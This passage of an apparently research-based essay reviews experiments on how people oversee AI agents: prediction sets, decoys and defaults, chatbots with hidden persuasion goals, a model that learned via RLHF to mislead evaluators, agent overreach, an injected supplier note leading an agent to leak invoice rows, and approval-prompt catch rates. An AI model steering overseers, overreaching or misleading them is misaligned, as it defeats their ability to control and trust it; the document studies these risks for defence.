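| 0.1 | 2 | The player, between two close options |
| 0.2 | 3 | The player, among three |
| 1 | 5 | The player, freely |

ε therefore works as a dial between no human choice and free choice. The size of the set still varies from step to step, because more squares qualify when the AI rates several almost equally. But this isn't conformal prediction, and the sets come with no guaranteed rate of containing the best move. The researchers chose ε by how well people played with it.

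The best settings were around 0.1. At the best one, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than unaided players' and 2.31% higher than the AI's. Rewards in this game count squares lost to fire, so if unaided players lose 100 squares, the AI loses about 72 and players with the best sets lose about 70. The AI playing alone would have achieved almost all of the improvement over unaided play.

The small remaining gain is still notable because the people were much worse players than the AI, yet they improved on its choices when the options were close. The gain was statistically significant, but the researchers picked the best setting and measured its advantage in the same games, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. They also used the same ε throughout each game. Varying ε to give the player more freedom in some situations than in others might work better.

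### Finding the best setting

A designer who can find the best ε should never do worse on average than the better of the AI and the person, because the possible settings include the AI acting alone and the person acting alone. Finding the best ε is difficult because every trial of a setting requires a person to play a game.

Straitouri and colleagues make the search easier by adding a small random bonus to every rating except the best. With ε at 0.1, a square rated 0.89 would be narrowly excluded without the bonus, but with it the square is included about 32% of the time. Small changes in ε then cause small changes in the probability of each set, so average performance can't jump between neighbouring settings. A result at one setting therefore helps predict results at nearby settings.

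Their algorithm starts with two intervals, 0 to ½ and ½ to 1. It has people play several games at the midpoint of each, discards any interval whose result is too far below the best, and cuts the remaining ones in half. It then repeats the process with more games in these smaller intervals until the budget runs out. When the researchers tested it on the recorded games, it found better settings than a method that spread the same budget evenly over 100 intervals.

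One example used a budget of 30,000 games. An office manager who handles ten requests a day would need more than eight years to supply that many answers, so a developer would have to pool data from many offices. The developer would also need a score for each outcome, which is easy to define for burnt squares but not for a well-organised archive.

### A robot that asks when several options remain

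Players in the wildfire game had to make a move at every step, even when only one was available. An agent can save the overseer this work by acting without asking when the set contains a single option. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot planner called KnowNo that does this.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and conformal prediction uses its confidence in each choice to select a set of them. If the set contains only the plastic bowl, the robot puts it in the microwave. If it contains both bowls, the robot asks the person to choose. The person can stop the robot if the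 right step is missing, and can describe the right step if the set includes the fifth choice.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the right step is missing from the set. The designer can therefore choose the success rate in advance. Ren and colleagues calibrated the robot on 400 example situations and added a margin so that, with 99% probability over the random draw of examples, the robot would reach the chosen rate.

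In a plan with several steps, the risks of the individual steps add up. The robot's earlier actions also affect which situations it meets later, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole plan as one case and score it by the lowest confidence the model gave to any of its correct steps.

In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10–24% less help than the baseline methods. These tests used language models from 2023. A better model should need help less often, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model makes the plans.

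The guarantee counts every failure equally, even though some are much more dangerous. A person can stop the robot when it offers two wrong steps, but if it finds only one step and is sure of it, it acts without a check. Suppose the sets miss the right step 10% of the time and contain a single option 60% of the time. If all the misses fell in that 60%, one in six unsupervised actions would be wrong. Misses don't always concentrate this way. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), an image classifier with a 95% target included the right label 96% of the time when its sets contained at most one label. But a 4% error rate is far too high for deleting the only copy of a contract, so an agent should ask before any irreversible action, even if it sees only one option.

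### When the right action is missing

A strict set creates a more serious problem when the AI has missed the right action, because the person can see the mistake but can't correct it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) says that a set causes *harm* when a person who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong because of it. The paper assumes that removing wrong answers never makes anyone do worse, so a set can cause harm only when it lacks the right answer.

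If people are right 76% of the time on their own, sets miss the right answer 10% of the time, and the two are unrelated, the harm rate is 7.6%. It is lower if the AI mostly misses answers that people would have missed too. Cresswell and colleagues found that people and the AI tended to struggle with the same examples, which suggests a lower harm rate on those tasks.

The assumption lets designers estimate the harm rate using only answers that people gave without help, and choose sets that keep the rate below a limit. But Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between harm and accuracy in data from two experiments. A designer who wants to avoid overruling people who were right may have to accept more mistakes overall.

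Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In the earlier calculation, people had to rescue faulty sets at nine times the rate at which they abandoned good ones. If the mistakes they prevent are 20 times as harmful as the ones they cause, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.45. An escape option that lowers accuracy on photographs could therefore be worth having in an office, where both options in a bad set might delete the contracts.

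The escape option could also be a "none of these" button that triggers the fallback, unlike the "Other" button, which asked people to supply a better answer on the spot. A manager who clicked it by mistake would lose some time but wouldn't carry out a wrong action. Without that button, a strict set takes away the overseer's veto, since they can choose between the agent's proposals but can't refuse them all. Neither the photograph study nor the wildfire game tested this kind of plain refusal.

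Refusals also provide data that a strict set can't. If the manager has to choose from the set, their choice is always in it, so the agent will appear never to miss anything. Developers who recalibrate on those choices would make the sets too small. To avoid this, they need either a "none of these" button or a sample of requests that the manager answers freely.

### Unfamiliar cases

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when new cases no longer resemble those used to train and calibrate the AI. They asked 600 people to label photographs from a list of 1,000 options. Some photographs were ordinary, and others had heavy blur or artificial snow or frost, which the AI had not seen before. People worked without help or were shown the AI's top guess, its top ten guesses, or a conformal set. They could also search for any other label.

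The AI's sets grew as it became less sure. These figures are for the difficult photographs in the experiment, 20 of each kind:

| Photographs | Top ten included the right label | Set included the right label | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90% | 30 |
| Corrupted | 40% | 90% | 60 |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, people were less accurate with sets than with the AI's top guesses on ordinary photographs, but sets helped more on corrupted ones. The disadvantage on ordinary photographs seems to contradict Cresswell and colleagues' results, but the two studies compared different things. Cresswell and colleagues' sets usually contained one to three answers out of at most 20, and neither the sets nor the lists of top guesses came with confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues showed confidence scores with the top guesses but not with the sets, which could contain dozens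 of labels.

Blur and snow broke the assumption that new cases resemble old ones, so the sets had no guarantee on corrupted photographs. They still did well, partly because the AI became less confident when the images were unclear. In other selections of corrupted photographs, however, the sets included the right label only about 80% of the time, against a target of 95%. A system that remains confident in unfamiliar cases would offer a short set and leave out the right answer. For example, an agent that has never encountered contracts stored among old backups might be sure that deleting the backups is right.

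Hullman and colleagues describe newer methods that adjust the threshold after recent misses, so the sets grow when conditions change. These methods need feedback on each miss, but a strict set hides misses. Even with good feedback, the first few misses happen before the threshold adjusts, so the methods suit settings where someone can undo mistakes.

### What a set leaves out

A conformal set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, and its cut-off doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a doctor judging a photograph of a patient's skin. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer the patient when the chance of melanoma is above about 5%. But if the set contains melanoma and psoriasis, the doctor can't tell whether that chance is 3% or 60%. And if the cut-off is 22%, as in the office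 example, the set would leave out melanoma even if its chance were 15%.

A reliable probability for each option would solve this, and Hullman and colleagues argue that it is much clearer how a rational person should use probabilities than how they should use a set. An overseer can use a set in several ways, such as checking their own answer against it or preparing for the worst possibility it contains, and these can lead to different decisions. But reliable probabilities are hard to get when there are many possible answers, and the raw confidence scores of neural networks often don't match real frequencies.

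Even accurate probabilities can mislead an overseer who knows something the AI doesn't. The probabilities are right on average given what the AI can see, but the overseer's extra information may change the answer completely. This limits how far the results for strict sets apply to AI agents. In the photograph study and the wildfire game, people had essentially the same information as the AI, so they had little to lose by giving up the options it ruled out. But the office manager knows where the contracts are, and a strict set could stop them from using that knowledge.

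## Experiments on steering a choice through the options shown

The systems that narrowed people's choices in those experiments had no stake in the answer. An agent may have a stake, and it can then steer the manager even if the manager makes the final choice. Psychologists and marketing researchers studied some ways to do this long before AI agents existed. More recent experiments gave language models a hidden goal and measured how far the models could move people towards it.

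### Adding an option that nobody wants

A *decoy* is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed that a decoy can draw people towards the option that beats it. One of their examples is a choice of beers:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
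| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Rival | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

Without the decoy, the buyer has to decide whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents. The decoy shouldn't affect that decision, since nobody should pay the same price for a worse beer. But with the decoy present, the target is better than another beer at the same price, while the rival costs more than both. The gap between 50 and 70 may also look smaller when the options include a 40.

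This effect contradicted standard models of choice, in which a new option could only take choices away from the existing ones. Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices like this in six categories: beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and film. Decoys raised the target's share by 9 percentage points on average, and the share of one car rose from 44% to 66%. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share differed by only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

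Later researchers often failed to find the effect. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or chose between familiar things such as films, and no decoy reliably led more people to choose its target. They then offered people a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516, with a 23% chance of $507 as the decoy. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

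*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports that 11 of 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect succeeded reliably, and finds that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions weaken it. In *Fast then slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) let people revise their choices as they thought, and found that the effect was mainly temporary.

Decoys matter most for *offered sets*, and an agent may well present its options in a form that suits decoys, such as a table of gigabytes, minutes and dollars. To steer the manager toward clearing the cache, an agent could add a second way of clearing it that frees less space and takes just as long. Decoys probably influence a manager who answers within seconds more than one who thinks it over. A program could remove any option that another one matches or beats on every listed measure, but it would miss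 near-decoys. Huber and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a shop could sell more $150 jackets by displaying one at $250.

### Defaults and silence

A default is what happens if the person does nothing, so it corresponds to the rule for what happens when the overseer doesn't respond. Columbia Business School describes a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson that combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. In a choice between two options, this means people choose the preselected one about 27% more often.

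*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives two well-known examples, while noting that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. In one company, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was preselected and 50% when it wasn't. The other example, a study of donation, also included people who had to choose actively:

| Rule | Share who chose to donate |
|---|---|
| Donate unless you object | 82% |
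| You must choose | 79% |
| Don't donate unless you agree | 42% |

In this experiment, making donation the default led to nearly the same number of donors as asking everyone, because most people were willing. Similarly, if most of an agent's proposals are acceptable, treating silence as consent would bring the approval rate close to what the overseer would have chosen, but the few harmful actions would also go through. Approval rates alone therefore can't show whether a silence rule is safe. Requiring an answer removes the default but adds to the overseer's workload.

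### Order and wording

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, separated the effect of putting an option first from the effect of arguing for it. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The program secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random, so about 20% of people should have picked one by chance. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five language models:

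| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Position had little effect. The result for search did not differ significantly from chance, and the result for the neutral chatbot was about 7 points above it. But these readers could look through all the options. With a *ranked list*, the overseer normally stops at the first acceptable entry, so order matters far more. Suppose a list has five equally good actions and the overseer would accept each one 60% of the time. Even with no bias, the overseer would choose the first 60% of the time, the second 24% and the fifth less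 than 2%. Shuffling the list would equalize these chances, but it would also discard any useful information in the agent's ranking.

Wording had a much larger effect, and the five models did not differ significantly. The models praised the sponsored books, wrote an average of 67 more words about each one and tailored the description to the reader. They described the rival books flatly or with caveats. Conversations in which the model did more to play down the rivals were the most likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since the models decided when to use each technique.

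Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it tried to hide its intent. Participants could swap their book for $1 afterwards, which resembles a fallback. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups, so the chance to refuse did not filter out the steered choices. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

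The stakes were low, and a randomly sponsored book may have suited the reader well. An office agent that undersells the footage archive to get the backups deleted could do much more harm.

With any form of proposal, an agent can go beyond playing down an option and leave it out. A *single proposal* leaves out every alternative, and a list or menu can leave out the footage. A request for a *permitted set* can omit a narrower rule that would have been enough. None of the experiments with AI advisers described here measured the effect of omission separately.

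### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that promoted harmful options. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations involving either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated all four, discussed them with a GPT-4o adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

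One adviser tried to help. A second had a hidden target and earned 100 points for steering the person to it, 50 for steering them to another harmful option, and none for the good option. A third had the same aim and also a list of established psychological tactics.

| Adviser | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
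| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the first two figures on purchases as 35.8% and 62.3%, but the effect size it reports fits the figures in the table. The list of tactics did not significantly change how often people moved to a harmful option. Most participants found the manipulative advisers helpful, including 87% of those who discussed purchases with the second adviser.

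The choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had information about each participant's personality. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, while others read cards that favoured one side. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation adds to a one-sided presentation.

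In policy and finance, the model changed more people's minds than the cards did. In health, the model won over more opponents than the cards only when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and without those instructions it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to be manipulative and in 8.8% when given only the covert goal. The two versions were still about equally effective in those conversations. Together with Sabour and colleagues' result, this suggests that an overseer can't count manipulative phrases to judge how strongly an agent is steering them.

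### Learning to persuade from approval

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the model its aim. Training can produce a similar tendency by accident. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that, in question answering and programming, a model trained with an imperfect reward learned to exploit people's weaknesses and convince them even when it was wrong.

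For comparison, the researchers also rewarded the model only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. They also mistakenly approved wrong answers much less often than after the first kind of training. On the questions, this training did not reward better explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and people often said they were unsure. Overseers may therefore veto an honest agent more often than a persuasive one, and developers who compare agents by approval rate could choose the wrong one.

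*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that training on people's preferences can reward flattery and agreement. A model can also gain approval or reward without being more useful by pandering, or by asking questions instead of making risky edits, as Cursor's Composer learned to do.

### What protects the person choosing

In the book experiment, labels (a warning and "Sponsored" tags) lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

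Smith and colleagues had more success by explaining the arguments themselves. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a language model that was secretly promoting a harmful view, for example by nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. For about half of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged suspect replies, and the person could open one to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive. With the warnings, beliefs moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the view the model was promoting, compared with 15.3 points without them. The 15.3-point shift is similar to the average of about 16 points in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an earlier study of 1,035 people.

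However, the interface got its information from the model's own plan, which listed the tactic and motive before each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried having another language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its answers hardly matched those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. A developer who can read an agent's reasoning might do better, if that reasoning is honest. Because every adviser was manipulative, the experiment couldn't test whether such warnings would also turn people against good advice.

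Asking overseers to form their own view first is not enough to prevent steering. Sabour, Akbulut and Smith and their colleagues all had participants record an opinion before the conversation, and the models still changed many of those opinions. Sabour and colleagues also showed the options in random order, but every participant in that study had both safeguards, so it can't show whether the safeguards reduced the harm. None of these experiments tested a required "none of these" button, or options drawn up by a second source, against a language model that was trying to steer the choice.

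A second source could supply missing options, but the agent could still undersell them if it wrote the descriptions. The book experiment suggests that the agent shouldn't write them. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but used the catalogue's original descriptions, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, less than half the rate with the persuasive chatbot. But the chatbot using the original descriptions also had no instruction to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show how much neutral descriptions would help against an agent that can still argue for its preferred option elsewhere in the conversation.

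## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

People who supervise a software agent usually see one command at a time, with buttons to allow or refuse it. They may have only a few seconds to judge a command that deletes a database. In three studies from 2026, researchers planted harmful requests among ordinary ones and counted how many people refused them.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

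Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user before running commands. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action instead and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the user and the classifier as overseers.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whichever button the tester pressed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier:

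| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6% and the classifier's was 89%. The careless overseer in the earlier calculations, who caught 14% of harmful proposals, was therefore realistic.

If a command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, six more than the classifier alone, so a person who reads every prompt adds very little to a classifier this good. Someone who saw only the few actions the classifier was unsure about might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that. After a block in auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session,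 which leaves a suspicious session to the person, the weaker overseer.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

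Because each person saw only one command, it is also unclear whether a careful minority would catch nearly everything or everyone pays attention about one time in seven. Selecting careful overseers would help an employer only in the first case.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a new default. The testers also had no work of their own to lose. A developer protecting a real project might read more carefully, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful too. Since the commands were clearly dangerous, people would probably catch even fewer subtly dangerous ones.

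The experiment also measured only catch rates. An overseer who refused everything would score 100%, so a full comparison would need to include how many harmless commands each overseer blocks. The classifier's catch rate, 89% in this experiment, can change with the attacks used and with improvements to the classifier. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

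### Standing rules that led back to the same question

If people stop reading prompts, they could instead decide in advance what the agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel preparations. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, the assistant booked the airport ride the user wanted, but also tried to buy $12 travel insurance and read the user's private messages.

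Yan compared three arrangements:

- With *case-by-case approval*, the participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- With *automatic review*, a language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it could not block anything itself.
- With *standing rules*, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

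| | Case by case | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for the action and its place in the day, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group.

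The rules offered little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". As a result, participants were prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group, and they approved 133. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The participants' own rules didn't save many prompts either. Someone who chose "ask" for everything would have seen only 13 prompts, because the five uncategorised actions ran without one. Participants saw 10.9 on average, so rules other than "ask" account for only about two of the seven prompts saved.

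An "ask" rule leads to a series of single proposals later, and only an "allow" rule creates a permitted set. So nearly all the overreach in this experiment reached people as single proposals, under every arrangement. The results show that people hesitate to commit to broad rules, but provide little evidence about how well a permitted set works once someone has approved it.

It is harder to explain why people with standing rules approved so much more of what they saw. Those who objected most strongly could choose "never" and so avoid the prompt, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Of all 245 overreach actions, including those that ran or stopped automatically, 60% still went through, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval. The mix of prompts doesn't explain the gap. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts under case-by-case approval, 52% under standing rules and 70% under automatic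 review, but approval rates didn't follow that order. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan has no data on their reasons.

Yan planned the comparison of outcomes in advance, but the analysis of which rules people chose and how they answered the prompts was exploratory. Assignment was also not fully random, because 19 of the 35 people with standing rules joined in a later round in which everyone received that arrangement. Without them, the gap between standing rules and case-by-case approval was still 25.0 points, so the late recruits do not explain it.

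The harm from participants' reluctance to commit is clearest in the private information category. Both actions in this category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Ten people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved 32 of the 46 requests they saw. If all 35 had chosen "never", the standing rules would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%. But participants could not know what would come up that day, and "never" would have been a worse choice for deletion because it would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary that the user wanted removed.

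People's decisions also sometimes differed from their earlier opinions. Before the task, they had answered general questions about similar actions. Of the overreach actions they had said an assistant should never take, 56 later came up as prompts, and they approved 24.

The time saved is uncertain. Standing rules took about half a minute to set, and the difference of 12.9 seconds in total time could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow over longer use, because people set the rules once and benefit from them every day. But the study was a simulation lasting about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. People may commit to a rule more readily after a week of answering the same question.

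### A harmless step that completes a forbidden sequence

Sometimes even a careful overseer can't judge an action from its description. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals.
2. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
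3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to send email, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is wrong only because of where the file's contents came from, which the prompt doesn't show. Shields have the same problem when they check each move without a record of earlier ones.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review requests like these. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

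- The *short prompt* briefly described the action.
- The *exact prompt* added details such as the file and the recipient.
- The *log* added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The *ledger* contained the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant ones in a statement above the buttons. In the invoice example, it explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the user's instructions.

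| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, and their workload was about the same. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory.

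The ledger didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence compresses these chains too much and suggest showing the steps that connect the original data to the pending action.

The tradeoff changes when harmful requests are rare. If an agent made 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and people kept the error rates and typical speeds from this experiment, replacing the short prompt with the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions. It would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and add nearly five hours of reading. That might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for temporary files.

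People's error rates would probably change in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rarer. With the short prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests when half of all requests were harmful. Under case-by-case approval, Yan's participants refused 60% of overreaching requests, which were seven of the 18 they saw. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session and refused it 14% of the time. The tasks and harms differed too much to isolate the effect of rarity, but a session with one dangerous command is much closer to ordinary use.

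The ledger depends on a program that tracks where each file came from, and this program can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models acting as agents. In 240 runs that contained an attack, the agents carried out harmful actions in 110 without the block and 13 with it. The number of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. Without its memory of earlier events, the program caught 16 of 80 violations that depended on those events, down from 69.

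A ledger also creates a new way to mislead the reviewer. If the program gets the history wrong, its confidently worded summary could persuade the reviewer to approve an action they would otherwise have questioned. Every statement in the ledger therefore links to the events behind it, but Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would notice a false statement.

### Approving a plan or each of its steps

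An agent can also present its whole plan for approval before it starts. The overseer then makes one decision instead of many and can see how the steps fit together, but has to judge them before knowing what the agent will find. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more closely, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently.

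He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, compared the two stages in an experiment with 248 people. The agent first wrote a plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both and some could do neither. The table shows how often the agent got the task right:

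| | Agent carried out the steps alone | Participant checked each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Participant could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these average differences was statistically significant, but the results varied widely between tasks. One plan combined two currency trades in a single step, so the agent always missed one of them. Editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Another plan, for setting an alarm, was already correct, and editing lowered the success rate from about 92% to 79% because some people made the plan worse.

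Checking each step helped most on the task involving a trip to Japan, where success rose from about 5% to 22%. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People couldn't have caught this mistake when they approved the plan, because the agent made it later. Similarly, if the office manager approves "archive finished projects", they still don't know which projects the agent will treat as finished.

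People were also poor judges of plans. Three of the six tasks came with flawed plans, and only 3% to 21% of the participants who couldn't edit plans distrusted each flawed one. Involvement at either stage added to participants' burden, and editing plans made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model whose plans had many more flaws than those of current agents. Rarer flaws would give people less reason to read plans closely, so better models don't necessarily make plan approval a better safeguard.

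In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Problematic actions occurred less often under the strategies based on plans, but people using these strategies did not show an equally large improvement in stopping such actions once they were visible. This suggests that agreeing on a plan mainly prevents problematic actions and does less to make the overseer more alert. Whether people intervened also depended on whether a risky moment stood out as needing their judgement.

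### Checking at intervals

An overseer can also check the work every few steps. Suppose a task has 12 steps of one minute each, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. A check takes half a minute and reveals any mistake, and the agent then has to redo everything since the last check, which we can assume it does correctly. The expected extra time is:

| When the overseer checks | Time spent checking | Expected time redoing work | Total |
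|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 6.0 min | 0.6 min | 6.6 min |
| After every fourth step | 1.5 min | 2.2 min | 3.7 min |
| Only at the end | 0.5 min | 5.5 min | 6.0 min |

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model of this trade-off in *When Should Users Check?* and used it to choose when an agent should ask for confirmation. They tested the result with 48 people, who each tried both intermediate checks and a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

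These checks come after the agent has acted, so they suit work that it can redo, such as compressing folders. Before deleting backups, the agent would need the overseer's answer.

They also depend on people recognising a mistake when they look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but did not run the check that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success in finding defects varied widely. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when the interface gave a long account of the agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues note that a display from the same research helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence. So an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked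 the right thing.

### Offering options instead of yes or no

People may commit more readily to a rule if they can choose its scope when a real request comes up. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a permission system that offers this choice. If an agent wants to search a file, the user can approve searches in that file alone or throughout its folder. The agent can then search within the approved area without asking, but must ask again before searching outside it.

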